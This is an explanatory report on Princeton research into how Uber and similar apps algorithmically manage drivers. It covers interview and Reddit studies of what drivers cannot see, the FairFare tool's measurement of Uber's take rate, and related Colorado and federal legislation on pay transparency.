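# Andrés Monroy-Hernández's research on gig workers and algorithmic management

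## How apps manage drivers and why the Princeton group studies it

Andrés Monroy-Hernández is a computer scientist at Princeton University who studies how rideshare and delivery apps manage the people who work through them. With students, postdocs and drivers' unions, he has interviewed drivers, collected their pay records, built software for union staff and studied small local competitors to the big apps. His research on these topics concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, monitor and discipline work that a human manager would otherwise direct. Lindsey Cameron of the Wharton School, interviewed in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, says that a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but will interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times.

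Companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash are platforms that match customers with workers through an app. In the United States, they mostly do not employ those workers. *Rideshare Transparency* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the group's study of what drivers cannot see, cites figures showing that more than 36% of American adults have used a rideshare platform and an estimated 5% of the workforce has driven for one.

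### One trip, from offer to payment

Even before a passenger requests a ride, the Uber app uses incentives rather than orders to direct drivers. Its map shows darker red patches where surge, the extra pay for periods of high demand, is higher. The app may also offer a "boost" (more money for trips that start in a certain zone at a certain time) or a "quest" (a bonus for completing a set number of trips, such as $25 for ten).

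When a passenger requests a ride, a matching system picks a driver. According to Rao and colleagues, Uber says the system considers distance, traffic and geography, and avoids pairing people who have had a bad encounter before. Drivers suspect that it also considers their ratings and how often they decline trips, but they have no way to check.

The chosen driver then typically has less than ten seconds to accept or refuse the offer, often while driving. The information in the offer varies by region because Uber pays drivers in two ways.

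In some places it uses a rate card, a published rate per mile and per minute. Minnesota's legal minimum for driver pay has the same form. The state's 2024 law, which Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) summarize in *FareShare*, requires at least $1.28 per mile and $0.31 per minute, so a 10-mile trip that takes 20 minutes must pay at least $19 ($12.80 for distance plus $6.20 for time). A driver on a rate card can check the pay after the ride, but has only a few seconds to work it out beforehand and doesn't know the exact total until the ride ends.

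Elsewhere Uber uses upfront pricing. Software sets the driver's pay for each trip, using inputs such as expected time, distance, location and vehicle type, and shows it before the driver accepts. Drivers no longer have to calculate their pay, but they also no longer know the formula. Upfront pricing can also shift risk to them. Drivers told Rao and colleagues that the upfront figure often fails to account for waits, extra stops and traffic, whereas a per-minute rate still pays them for time spent in a jam. Uber has not published when each market switched. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) say they believe, based on popular blogs, that the company piloted the model in California in 2019 and expanded it to many other American markets in early 2022.

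The passenger agrees to a separate price, which software also sets. Under both pay models, the gap between what the passenger pays and what the driver gets varies from trip to trip. The platform's take rate is the percentage of the passenger's payment that it keeps, excluding tips. A driver who sees only their own pay cannot calculate it.

During the ride, the app computes a route, though drivers may follow Google Maps or Waze instead. Afterwards, driver and passenger rate each other. Drivers' acceptance and cancellation rates help determine their status tier, and the tiers carry different rewards. Uber's tiers are Blue, Gold, Platinum and Diamond. The most severe sanction is deactivation, which removes a driver's access to the app and ends their income from it. In *FareShare*, Rao and colleagues review earlier research that found platforms may restrict accounts over acceptance rates, ratings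 or alleged policy violations.

### Contractors with a boss

American law usually treats these drivers as independent contractors, self-employed people who choose which jobs to take and how to do them. A company that gave them direct orders would start to look like their employer, with an employer's obligations. So platforms direct the work through incentives, rankings and selective information, a practice researchers call "soft control".

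Deactivation has the effect of a dismissal, and Rao and colleagues call it "algorithmic firing", but drivers, as contractors, lack the legal protections against unfair dismissal that an employee might have. Before Washington State changed its law, platforms there could cut drivers off without an explanation or a clear way to appeal, and drivers had to prove their innocence. Some could not open the account that held their earnings history. When the researchers surveyed the rules in May 2025, they found state and city measures but no federal law on rideshare work. Washington, Colorado and Seattle had addressed deactivation, Minnesota and New York City had addressed pay, and Chicago had addressed the release of trip data.

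Drivers' status as independent contractors also keeps them out of view in official statistics. No stable system tracks contractors' wages or injuries, so regulators who want to know what drivers earn depend heavily on companies that have reasons to withhold that information. Economists and the Princeton group call the underlying condition information asymmetry, meaning that the platform knows much more about a job than the worker who must accept or refuse it.

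### The researchers and their sympathies

According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Monroy-Hernández grew up in Mexico, where his parents belonged to an organization that tried to help workers at newly arrived American car factories unionize. The magazine quotes him as saying that a "union-friendly home" probably influenced his research. He earned his doctorate at MIT, then spent a decade in corporate research at Microsoft and Snap, the maker of Snapchat. He came to Princeton in the fall of 2021. Sharlach (2021) reported in *Social computing researcher views code as an engine for change* that Monroy-Hernández's new Human-Computer Interaction Lab would focus on the future of work, including community-driven platforms for gig work. He is also affiliated with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where engineers work alongside social scientists and policy specialists.

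Much of the driver research is done through the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, which launched in 2022 and works with two unions, Colorado Independent Drivers United and Washington State's Drivers Union. It conducts algorithmic audits, in which outsiders investigate a system's decisions by collecting and comparing its outputs. Here, the outputs are trip and pay records that drivers donate. Mozilla's *Auditing AI* (2023) lists the Observatory's first app, Gigbox, among eight projects to receive up to $50,000 each.

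Mozilla's *Giving Gig Workers the Transparency They Deserve* traces the Observatory to work by Dana Calacci and Danny Spitzberg on tools that let gig workers investigate their own conditions. Calacci had built one such tool, the Shipt Calculator, for people who shop and deliver through the grocery app Shipt. Slate's *The Problem with Gig Work* (2023) recounts that in 2020 two of those workers realized that the pay algorithm had changed and that they could no longer tell what a job would pay. The Calculator read pay figures automatically from workers' screenshots. Workers still had to gather the screenshots themselves, and the Princeton group later built tools to remove that chore.

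Monroy-Hernández is the senior figure on these projects, but others lead most of the papers. Varun Nagaraj Rao, a Princeton doctoral student, is first author of both *Rideshare Transparency* and *FareShare*, which describes a tool for drivers whom platforms have locked out. Rao, Calacci (now at Penn State) and Samantha Dalal share first authorship of *FairFare*, the paper on the tool that measures Uber's take rate. Dalal did much of this work at the University of Colorado Boulder and is now a postdoc at Princeton. Princeton HCI's *Publications* lists Yuhan Liu and Amna Liaqat first on the study of independent food delivery platforms.

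None of the researchers claims to be neutral. "As academics, we advocate for increased transparency in technology platforms," Rao and colleagues write, and they disclose that one author drives part-time for Uber. Calacci and colleagues disclose that one author was a part-time organizer for the union that took part in the study and another was a part-time Uber driver. They also acknowledge that their sympathy towards workers probably affected how they collected and analyzed data.

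The researchers' sympathy is a greater concern for some findings than for others. It can do little to change a percentage calculated from payment records, although it can influence which percentage researchers choose to calculate. It can affect interviews more. The union organizers whom Calacci and colleagues asked about FairFare were largely uncritical of it, and the researchers concede that the organizers may have been reluctant to criticize a team they hoped to keep working with.

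### What Monroy-Hernández says about AI and work

Monroy-Hernández's public remarks are brief and mostly concern opacity. In *Students Partner on Tech Projects Designed to Help Workers*, he told Tomlinson (2025) that in the gig economy "you don't have a human boss" and "your boss is the algorithm." Tomlinson writes that news coverage of the future of work usually focuses on the jobs AI may displace, while Monroy-Hernández is more interested in how technology is affecting low-income workers now.

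His seminar, Designing the Future of Work, covers both Uber drivers, whose work is shaped by AI systems, and workers who help build those systems. In spring 2025, one student team helped Drivers Union make sense of data from deactivation cases. Another worked with an African cooperative of data labelers and content moderators, who do this work for companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

Monroy-Hernández told Schwarz (2025), in *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*, that FairFare was meant to shed light on "opaque algorithms that make decisions for people". In the same article, he voiced the researchers' hope that companies will share their data voluntarily and make the tool unnecessary. That hope is hard to reconcile with a paper he co-wrote. *Rideshare Transparency* argues that platforms profit from knowing more than everyone else in the transaction, and so have no incentive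 to publish detailed data unless a law makes them.

### Accountability, and whose interests the software serves

For drivers, accountability depends on who can inspect a decision and who can contest it. Drivers can look up their own past trips, but one driver's history reveals little about how the system treats drivers in general. In the European Union, individuals have a legal right to request the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a London group, tried to use such requests to pool drivers' records, but Calacci and colleagues report that platforms hampered the effort by not complying.

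Calacci and colleagues cite earlier reviews of the auditing field which concluded that audits help people investigate an algorithm but do not by themselves hold anyone to account. A driver might be able to show that a deactivation rested on a false complaint, but the proof does very little good without an appeals panel, or someone else with the power to restore the account. This is why so much of the Princeton work ends up in legislatures and arbitration hearings.

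An AI system is aligned when it pursues the aims and interests of the people it serves or affects. This is difficult for a fare algorithm because riders want cheap trips, drivers want better pay, and the company wants a margin. The software could do what Uber built it to do and still work against the driver. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a paper from outside the Princeton group, treats such conflicts as a general feature of alignment. It argues that the more people whose values count, the less those values overlap, until "human values" becomes too vague to design for. According to the paper, the most consequential misalignment occurs when the people affected by a system are not the ones who create it, deploy it or profit from it, such as when an algorithm optimizes for corporate profit at the expense of public welfare. The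 paper's remedy includes better ways to settle competing interests and ensure accountability, which again raises the issue of inspection and appeal.

The Princeton group uses similar vocabulary once, when Rao and colleagues write of "the misalignment between platform interests and drivers' transparency needs". They mean a conflict between a company and its workers, not anything about a model's objective.

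Monroy-Hernández has only a thin connection to research that goes by the name "alignment". He is one of fifteen people listed for *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a workshop held in April 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Alignment in this sense is a continuing process in which people and AI systems both adapt, rather than a one-time fitting of the system to human values. He also co-wrote a short paper with the same main title for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in which Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) call for aligning AI with the values of "individuals and society". Neither the workshop description nor the paper's abstract mentions gig work. He is not an author of *Position*, the longer paper in which Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) develop the framework.

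Drivers already adapt to the software, for instance by accepting every trip to protect their acceptance rate, but they have almost no way to make the software adapt to them. Their situation would be a good test case for a two-way theory of alignment, though this is an inference from Monroy-Hernández's research and not a position he has taken in these works.

Disclosure alone would not resolve the conflict of interests, since a driver who can see exactly how Uber divided a fare still takes home the same money. Monroy-Hernández has talked about changing who owns the apps. In Princeton Engineering's *Disrupting the disruptors, with or without blockchain* (2023), he asked what a driver-owned Uber would look like and what DoorDash would be if local restaurants owned it. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, his lab is building an app that will direct customers to the nearest driver-owned service.

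## What drivers cannot see, and the disclosures proposed in response

For *Rideshare Transparency* (April 2025), Rao and colleagues interviewed nine drivers and used a language model to analyze four years of drivers' Reddit posts to find out what drivers want to know but cannot see. They propose that the law require platforms to publish 51 kinds of data. The interviews give good reason to think that some features of the apps confuse drivers or push them into unsafe choices. The Reddit counts are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

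### Nine drivers and ten screenshots

Varun Nagaraj Rao met the drivers in person in November and December 2023, for about 90 minutes each. They were seven men and two women, most based within 100 miles of Princeton. One had driven for two months and completed 500 rides, while another had completed 23,000 over seven years. Only three drove full-time.

Each driver worked through ten printed screenshots of the Uber app that followed a trip from the offer to the rating. Drivers circled anything they felt unsure about, wrote in what they would have liked to see, and described times when the missing information had affected a decision. Earlier design research had mostly asked gig workers to react to imaginary systems, while these drivers' complaints were about a real app.

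Nine people are too few to show how common a problem is, and the researchers say they weren't trying to generalize. But drivers use the same app, so a few of them are enough to establish that, for example, the surge map leaves people unsure where the extra pay begins.

### Counting complaints with a language model

For breadth, the researchers downloaded 65,377 posts and 1,392,776 comments from two Reddit forums for Uber and Lyft drivers, covering 2019 to 2022. The largest earlier study they found had sorted about 2,600 posts by hand. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at a cost of $1,662. Rao, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *QuaLLM*, describe the method, which uses four prompts in sequence:

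1. **Generate.** The model received five posts at a time, with their comments, and listed drivers' concerns about the platforms' algorithms. It had to merge similar concerns and attach a quotation to each, which the researchers found helped to prevent invented ones. This produced 58,728 concerns.
2. **Classify.** The model filed each concern under transparency, predictability, safety, fairness or "other".
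3. **Aggregate.** Within each of the four themes, it named the five most frequent complaints.
4. **Count.** It went back through the concerns and assigned each to one of those five complaints or to "other".

The researchers then selected the complaints they considered relevant to transparency and grouped them by the four subjects that had emerged from the interviews. That left 31,340 complaints: 11,490 about promotions, 9,083 about fares, 7,221 about task allocation (who gets which trip) and 3,546 about routes. An appendix to the paper swaps the totals for fares and routes, but the detailed counts add up to the figures given here.

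To check the first step, two researchers read 125 posts and their 2,511 comments and listed the concerns themselves. The model found 78% of the concerns on their list (its completeness score), but only 55% of the concerns it listed were also on theirs (its factuality score). Most of the extra items came from what drivers had written but had little to do with algorithms. On samples of 100 concerns, the model's choice of theme matched the researchers' 74% of the time, and its final sorting matched 82% of the time.

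If the sample was typical, the classification step moved at most two in five of the stray items into "other", since about 45% of the concerns the model produced were strays and only 18.5% of all concerns went into that category. Rao and colleagues say the step moved most of the strays, and argue that the low factuality score therefore matters less than it seems. They later dropped another 16,533 concerns, which may have removed many more strays, but they report no check of the remaining 31,340 against the original posts.

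The totals also don't measure how many drivers raised each concern, because the model merged similar complaints within each batch. One "concern" might represent a single complaint or complaints from dozens of drivers. The first prompt focused specifically on a lack of information about the platforms' algorithms, so the totals can't show that drivers mind secrecy more than low pay. Some of the 31,340 concerns are themselves about pay, including 1,429 in the routes group about poor pay for long pickups and waits.

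The researchers take the agreement between the Reddit posts and the interviews as a sign that the harms are widespread, but the two sources are not fully independent. The screenshots came from the same two forums, some of the recruitment ads ran there, and the model sorted the posts into themes drawn partly from the interviews. Reddit users may also be more opinionated, more comfortable with technology and more often male than other drivers, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and English-language forums leave out many immigrants. The posts stop in 2022, when upfront pricing reached many American markets, so most of the fare complaints probably predate it.

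The complaints are believable because studies from outside the Princeton group report similar ones. Zhang (2024), in *Demystifying Technology for Policymaking*, reviews interviews, workshops and forum studies in which drivers describe similar trouble with quests, surge, status tiers and upfront pricing. Zhang also notes a weakness of such research, which can rarely connect a driver's account to what the platform did. Only the platforms hold the data needed to check these accounts.

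### What drivers were missing

More than half of the complaints about promotions were about understanding or qualifying for bonuses and quests. One driver told Rao about an offer of $200 for 40 rides. She said it paid nothing extra if those rides had already earned her $200. Rao and colleagues accept her account and describe quests as topping earnings up to a set level, but their background section, like Zhang, describes a quest as money on top of ride earnings. The driver may have been offered a different kind of promotion or misread this one, but either way the terms were not clear to her.

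Experienced drivers cope by ignoring promotions. One had learned that a $19 surge would probably be $8 by the time she reached it. Drivers wanted the full terms next to the offer, and one man suggested that drivers get a text message before a surge with an estimate of what they could earn.

Drivers have trouble predicting what a trip will be worth. One earned about $13 for a job that included an hour in traffic. Drivers make up for bad fares by working longer hours, switching to Lyft, or driving ten miles away before turning the app back on. They asked to see the total fare before accepting a trip and, after the ride, the distance, the time and the rate for each, so they could judge whether the pay was fair. One driver doubted that better information was the main issue, saying that if the pay were fair, "a lot of these issues wouldn't be a thing".

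Not knowing how trips are allocated can put drivers in danger. One woman disliked picking up passengers in certain neighborhoods late at night but took the trips anyway, because she thought cancelling might damage her rating. Other drivers stay polite to unruly passengers to protect their ratings, or compare offers with one another to work out what the software rewards. Drivers wanted Uber to explain, after the fact, how acceptance and cancellation rates had affected their offers, and to stop counting cancellations made for safety.

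Drivers complained least about routes, but these complaints included the most obvious hazard, which was having to respond to offers while driving. One man received an offer while crossing a bridge at about 60 miles an hour. Another had set his app to accept every offer, which protected his acceptance rate and let him watch the road but sometimes left him with badly paid trips. Drivers proposed a hold button that would keep an offer open until they had stopped. They also wanted to see the name of the destination town or a nearby landmark, since drivers in the lower status tiers get less information about where a trip is going.

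### Two rate cards beside a highway

One New Jersey driver gave Rao screenshots of two Uber rate cards. For pickups east of the Garden State Parkway, the card showed $1.23 a mile and $0.21 a minute. For pickups west of it, the card showed $0.70 and $0.18. The pickup points may be less than a mile apart. A 5-mile trip that takes 12 minutes would therefore pay:

- **East:** (5 × $1.23) + (12 × $0.21) = $8.67
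- **West:** (5 × $0.70) + (12 × $0.18) = $5.66

The same amount of driving earns 53% more on the east side.

Rao and colleagues call this evidence of "algorithmic wage discrimination". So does Princeton CITP's *Building on Colorado's Success*, a blog post by the group, which applies the term to different wages for similar work "based on individual data". The rate cards show only that pay varies by place, and nothing in the screenshots suggests that a second driver picking up on the east side would get a different rate. Demonstrating individual discrimination would require evidence that the app offered two drivers different pay for the same trip at the same time. Another of the nine drivers said he had seen roughly this with two phones, but the paper contains no record of what he saw.

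Pay that varies by place could still be unfair, for example if the side of the highway with lower pay is also the poorer one. Testing for that requires data on many trips by many drivers.

### The proposed transparency report

Because the researchers doubt that platforms will volunteer such data, they want the law to require regular transparency reports. A rideshare company would have to publish them if its software does any one of four things:

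- sets drivers' pay and varies it for rides of similar distance or duration
- matches drivers with riders
- varies the platform's fee from ride to ride
- offers incentives that differ from driver to driver

Uber and Lyft do all four. Because the proposal sets no minimum size, the matching test alone would also cover almost any other ride app, including the small driver-owned apps that Monroy-Hernández hopes to encourage.

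| Subject | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 24 | Times of request, pickup and drop-off; ZIP codes; rider price; driver's pay; platform's fee |
| Drivers | 11 | Average hourly earnings and acceptance rates by location; breakdowns by age, gender and race |
| Algorithms | 9 | Each model's inputs and outputs; current quests and surges; assessments of major changes |
| Policies | 7 | Rate cards; minimum earnings; safety incidents; deactivations, appeals and their outcomes |

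The Federal Trade Commission and local transport authorities would either collect the data or make platforms publish it in one central store. Anyone could search it on a website or query it in bulk with their own software. Platforms would keep the data for one year and government agencies for seven.

The group had already taken the idea to policymakers in June 2024. *Call for Transparency in Rideshare Platform Operations* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) asks for monthly data releases covering every trip in an area. It also asks for legal protection for the drivers and researchers who use the data, because some drivers had feared reprisals for giving the group interviews.

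These disclosures would help a union or a researcher more than a driver with ten seconds to answer an offer. The memo defends that choice by arguing that more detail on the offer screen could overload someone who is driving, whereas lasting records would help drivers plan. But the reports would not give drivers a hold button or stop safety cancellations from counting against them.

The list of indicators also lacks a code, even an anonymous one, that would link trips by the same driver, and its figures on drivers are averages or percentages for an area. A researcher could discover that similar trips paid different amounts but couldn't tell whether Uber was consistently paying certain people less. Platforms would have to list the inputs to their pay models, which would at least show whether acceptance rates are among them, though not how those rates affected anyone's pay.

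### How the objections hold up

Companies could comply with disclosure rules and still reveal very little. Rao and colleagues cite research on other industries in which firms chose their own measurements, and they warn of "transparency washing", meaning disclosures that distract from questions about corporate power. In the memo, they propose that the law set the level of detail, the format and the schedule. Their own list of disclosures needs to be more specific. It includes average hourly earnings but doesn't specify whether the time a driver spends waiting for an offer counts, which could change the figure a great deal.

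On trade secrets, Rao and colleagues say that platforms can disclose an algorithm's inputs and outputs without handing over the code. They add that Uber's secrecy claims were found "seriously misleading" in California. This argument works well for fares and pickup locations, but less well for two other things they request, the architecture of each model and the weight it gives to each input, which come much closer to describing how the product works.

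The 2025 paper raises two economic objections that the memo doesn't address. Published incentives could make collusion easier, since in a market with two dominant companies, each could watch what the other pays drivers and avoid outbidding it. Published surge zones could also attract so many drivers that the extra pay disappears. Monthly releases would avoid the crowding by delaying the data, but the paper also proposes daily updates and lists of ongoing surges. Delayed data would still be useful for an audit, but it wouldn't help a driver decide where to go tonight. The delay would also do less to prevent collusion, since a competitor could still learn from last month's pay rates.

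Privacy involves a similar trade-off. The memo cites Chicago, which publishes rideshare trips after removing identities and grouping some of the data. The 51 indicators include the time of each stage of a trip and the ZIP codes where it starts and ends, so in a quiet area, someone who saw a neighbor get into a car might find the trip's fare and tip. Coarser data would prevent this but make it harder to compare similar trips. Platforms have already dismissed research that found price bias across neighborhoods in Chicago's data, saying it overlooked factors such as the purpose of the trip and the time of day.

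Chicago officials told the group that their system costs about $65,000 a year, plus $35,000 to set up. The memo calls these very rough estimates. They cover a city's hosting and labor, but not the work a company would have to do to compile all 51 indicators.

### From publishing pay to restricting how companies set it

Even if the proposed reports showed that Uber offers less to drivers who are likely to accept less, the practice might be legal. Princeton CITP concedes that variable pay isn't unlawful unless it depends on a protected characteristic or falls below a minimum wage. The group's preferred precedent is Facebook's public library of ads, which led to research, lawsuits and a settlement that changed how the company targets job and housing ads. But the law already prohibited discrimination in jobs and housing, so the evidence could support legal claims.

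The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026) would have created such a prohibition by barring companies from setting an individual's pay with software that analyzes "surveillance data", meaning data observed or inferred about people's personal characteristics, online behavior or biometrics. The bill covered contractors as well as employees. Its definition of wages included bonuses and any task assignments that directly affect earnings, so it would have applied to quests and to the matching of drivers with trips.

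A company could still have paid individuals differently for seniority or for how they did the job, but it would have had to tell workers in advance, in plain language, what data it used and how. The company would have had the burden of proving all this. Workers could also have asked for that information and challenged errors in the data.

The bill targeted the practice that the driver with the two phones suspected. It probably would not have affected the New Jersey rate cards, which depend on where a trip starts, not on who is driving. It might also have let Uber keep using acceptance rates to set pay, if a court counted them as a measure of performance and Uber disclosed the practice.

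The Senate passed the bill 19 to 15 and the House passed it 41 to 23, according to its official history, the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on June 2, 2026. The Colorado Sun's *Polis vetoes three progressive bills* (2026) quotes his objection that it would capture any technology that "incidentally influences a price or wage amount". The text excludes incidental factors, but anything more than incidental would count, which is a low bar. Polis also objected that the bill would punish lower prices as well as higher ones, but that argument concerns shoppers and has little to do with drivers' pay. Two years earlier, he had signed Colorado's rideshare transparency law.

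A federal bill, the Empowering App-Based Workers Act, combines the two approaches. Human Rights Watch's *New Bill Could Curb Exploitation of US Gig Workers* (2025) reports that the bill would make platforms disclose how they use algorithms to manage workers and would guarantee rideshare drivers at least 75% of each fare. NELP's *Empowering App-Based Workers Act Urgently Needed Legislation* (2026), a brief from a workers' rights group, adds that the bill would ban platforms from paying workers differently for the same work because of traits unrelated to the job's cost. Depending on what counts as the same work, this ban could also apply to the New Jersey rate cards.

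Any such ban can be enforced only if someone can prove a violation. In *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, Wilneida Negrón argues that regulators should be able to audit a "decision trail" for software that affects pay: the data it used, the rule it applied, what changed and who approved the change. Negrón writes mainly about employers' payroll systems, but a similar trail for ride offers would fill the gap in the Princeton list by letting an investigator see why two drivers got different offers for the same trip.

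## How FairFare measures the share of each fare that Uber keeps

FairFare is a web tool that collects drivers' Uber pay records and calculates Uber's share of the fare (its take rate) on each trip. Calacci and colleagues used it to analyze 76,625 trips by 45 Colorado drivers and found that Uber kept about 30% of the fare on average. The records are good evidence that the split varies widely from trip to trip. The average is less reliable, because the published figures don't quite match the published formula and the researchers left out trips on which Uber's fee was negative.

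### Why the union chose the take rate

When the project began in June 2023, a bill that Colorado Independent Drivers United supported had just failed in the state legislature. It would have required companies such as Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart to tell drivers and customers the price of each ride and the percentage each side received, according to The Sum & Substance's *Gig-worker transparency bill runs out of gas* (2023). A Senate committee rejected it 5 to 2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2023). Some organizers blamed their own preparation. Company lobbyists could quote internal data, and the organizers thought this made legislators trust the lobbyists more.

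Union members first considered investigating bonuses and quests, which they suspected the platforms made hard to earn. But drivers would have had to take a screenshot of each offer before it expired, often while driving. In late July an organizer suggested investigating the take rate instead. Several members had calmed passengers who were angry about the price by showing them how little of it went to the driver. Measuring the take rate required only the passenger's price and the driver's pay for each trip.

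To get the passenger's price, the researchers proposed putting a flyer with a QR code in each car. Passengers would scan it and enter what they had paid, and drivers would enter their own pay separately. The drivers rejected the plan because it could lead to deactivation. A passenger might complain about a driver who brought up pay, or Uber might treat the flyer as third-party advertising, which its terms forbid.

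A member of the team then found Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves payroll data from gig workers' accounts. Its Uber records included what the rider paid. Two researchers tested it by taking several rides together, one as driver and one as passenger, and Argyle's figures matched what both saw in the app.

### From a driver's account to a percentage

FairFare works in five steps:

1. **Consent.** The driver opens the site on a phone, names a union if they wish, and agrees to share data with the researchers.
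2. **Linking.** The driver logs in to Uber through Argyle, which retrieves the whole trip history and updates it daily.
3. **Survey.** FairFare texts the driver a link to three questions: what they think Uber's take rate is, what would be fair, and what affects it most. It then shows them their actual average, highest and lowest rates.
4. **Cleaning.** The software removes food deliveries, cancelled rides, trips with missing data and trips with a negative take rate.
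5. **Reporting.** The researchers calculate the results and send organizers slides with charts and short explanations.

The tool covers only Uber because Argyle's Lyft records did not include rider prices. It stores names separately from trips, and drivers can have their data deleted. They still have to trust both Argyle and the researchers, and Uber could use a subpoena to find out who took part.

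The formula is:

**Take rate = platform fees ÷ (rider price − tips) × 100**

"Platform fees" are the amounts Argyle lists as the platform's charges to the driver. The calculation leaves out bonuses, taxes and toll refunds. On the average trip, the rider paid $24.71, Uber's fees were $7.44, the driver's base pay was $13.60 and the tip was $2.82. The formula gives $7.44 ÷ ($24.71 − $2.82), or 34%. The published average is 30%, which matches the fees divided by the full price, including the tip.

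That could be a mistake, or it could come from how the researchers averaged. Suppose Uber takes $1 of a $10 fare and $16 of a $40 fare. The rates are 10% and 40%, which average 25%, yet Uber has kept $17 of $50, or 34%. If the researchers calculated a rate for each trip and then averaged the rates, the result need not match a rate worked out from average dollars. The figures for surge and airport trips don't settle the matter:

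| Trips | Rider price | Fees | Tips | Fees ÷ (price − tips) | Fees ÷ full price | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $24.71 | $7.44 | $2.82 | 34% | 30% | 30% |
| Surge | $30.64 | $10.38 | $3.36 | 38% | 34% | 31% |
| Airport | $58.74 | $17.31 | $7.54 | 34% | 29% | 29% |

Leaving tips in the price reproduces the published rate for all trips and for airport trips, but not for surge trips. The preprint does not explain this. Its appendix also gives an average price of $17.99 for the same drivers and trips. That can't be right if the other averages are, because fees and base pay alone total about $21. Until someone reconciles these numbers, the safer claim is that Uber's average cut was between 30% and 34%.

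### What the trips showed

Uber's average take rate peaked at about 44% around 2021–2022 and fell to about 24% in 2024, before starting to rise again. The rate varied much more from trip to trip. Schwarz reports that Uber kept as much as 80% of a few fares and as little as 10% of others, and quotes Dalal as saying that drivers struggle to establish a stable routine when they can't predict how fares will be split.

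On average, drivers guessed that Uber took 55% and thought 21% would be fair, while its actual rate on their trips was 33%. (The 33% may differ from the overall 30% because it gives each driver equal weight, though the researchers don't say.) Uber took well below 21% on some trips, and among drivers outside Colorado its actual average was close to what they thought fair. Princeton CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare* therefore overstates the finding when it says the take rate was "always" more than drivers would consider fair.

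Uber's share fell after 2022, while upfront pricing was spreading, which is hard to reconcile with the common complaint that upfront pricing raised Uber's cut. The researchers couldn't test this directly because they didn't know when Colorado switched. The fall is also hard to reconcile with another of the Observatory's findings, reported by Westword, that base pay for Colorado drivers dropped from about $1.50 a mile in 2019 to around 50 cents in 2024. If Uber was keeping only 24% by then, riders' prices per mile must have fallen by more than half, and nobody in this debate suggests that they did. The two findings may come from different mixes of trips, or "fees" and "base pay" may have stopped covering everything they once did. Publishing the rider price per mile for each year would help explain the discrepancy.

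Calacci and colleagues also conclude that Uber keeps a larger share of airport fares, because the most common take rate was 28.5% for airport trips and 27.2% for others. But the average for airport trips was 29%, slightly below the overall average, so it isn't clear that Uber keeps more of a typical airport fare. Their claim about surge trips has more support, because both the most common rate (38.9%) and the average (31%) were higher. Still, drivers may have received more of the surge money than these rates imply. Fees, base pay and tips don't account for $3.10 of the average surge price, compared with $0.85 for all trips, and some of that $3.10 may be the surge bonus paid to drivers.

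### Which trips are missing

The union recruited drivers through its email list, a WhatsApp group and visits to the local airport. Drivers who already suspected Uber of taking too much may have been more likely to join, which can affect whose records are in the sample but not what those records show. The data for the early years also come only from drivers who still had accounts to link in 2023 or later. A larger group outside Colorado, with 440 drivers and 758,409 trips, provides some support because it had a similar average (28%) and a similar rise and fall. Those drivers were also volunteers, and many joined after a progressive news organization publicized the tool.

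Removing negative take rates is a bigger problem. A rate is negative when Uber subsidizes a trip, for instance by giving the rider a discount. In March 2026, Uber executive Harry Hartfield told Colorado legislators that about 25% of the company's rides in the state lose money, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* (2026). If a quarter of trips had a take rate of −10% and the rest averaged 30%, the true average would be 20%, instead of the 30% left after removing the negative rates. The effect is probably smaller, because Uber may count a trip as a loss after paying for insurance, even if it kept part of the fare. The researchers don't report how many trips they removed.

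The take rate also isn't a profit margin. Uber says that part of what it keeps goes to taxes and insurance, and Uber and Lyft representatives told the legislators that state mandates, including insurance, cost them more than 20% of each ride. Outsiders can't check these claims from trip records, so FairFare can show how a fare was divided but not whether Uber kept more than it needed to run the service.

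### From slides to Senate Bill 24-75

The researchers gave the union its first report in October 2023, in time for the next legislative session. Governor Polis signed Senate Bill 24-75 on June 5, 2024. One of its two lead senators, Kevin Priola, had voted to kill the 2023 bill. The new bill covered only rideshare companies and left delivery apps to a separate law. This narrower scope, as well as better data, could explain why it did better than the 2023 bill.

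The main evidence that FairFare influenced the law is a 45-minute interview with two union officers that summer. They said the research "gave us a clearer picture of what to debate" and helped them demand transparency. Calacci and colleagues write in their conclusion that the data "directly influenced" the law's language, but elsewhere they concede that they can't trace any phrase in it to FairFare. They also warn of response bias, and the paper contains no interviews with legislators or company lobbyists. Colorado Independent Drivers United takes credit for the law in its *Driver Support Organization (DSO) Application* (2025) and mentions research with Princeton, but doesn't name the tool. FairFare probably made the organizers better prepared, but there is no good evidence that it changed a vote.

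The most useful data for the organizers were the trips on which Uber kept 80% or more. These trips supported stories drivers had told for years, while Uber's average share was lower than members believed and hid the worst cases. The extreme trips are relevant to a disclosure law because they show that a driver can't infer Uber's share of one fare from its share of another. They are much weaker evidence of whether Uber takes too much overall.

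The law's disclosure rules took effect on February 1, 2025. The Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion ("INFO") #23B* (2025) explains what companies must show:

- **With each offer:** the driver's pay, the direction and distance to the rider, the expected miles and time, and any tip already promised
- **After each trip:** what the rider paid, what the driver received and the tip, on a single screen
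- **To the rider, before the option to tip:** the price and the driver's pay
- **At least monthly:** the driver's total pay, miles and time, including time spent waiting for requests

A driver can calculate a take rate by subtracting their pay from the rider's price, but it won't match FairFare's because it counts everything the driver didn't get, including taxes. On FairFare's average trip, the driver's calculation would give 38% if the driver got no bonus.

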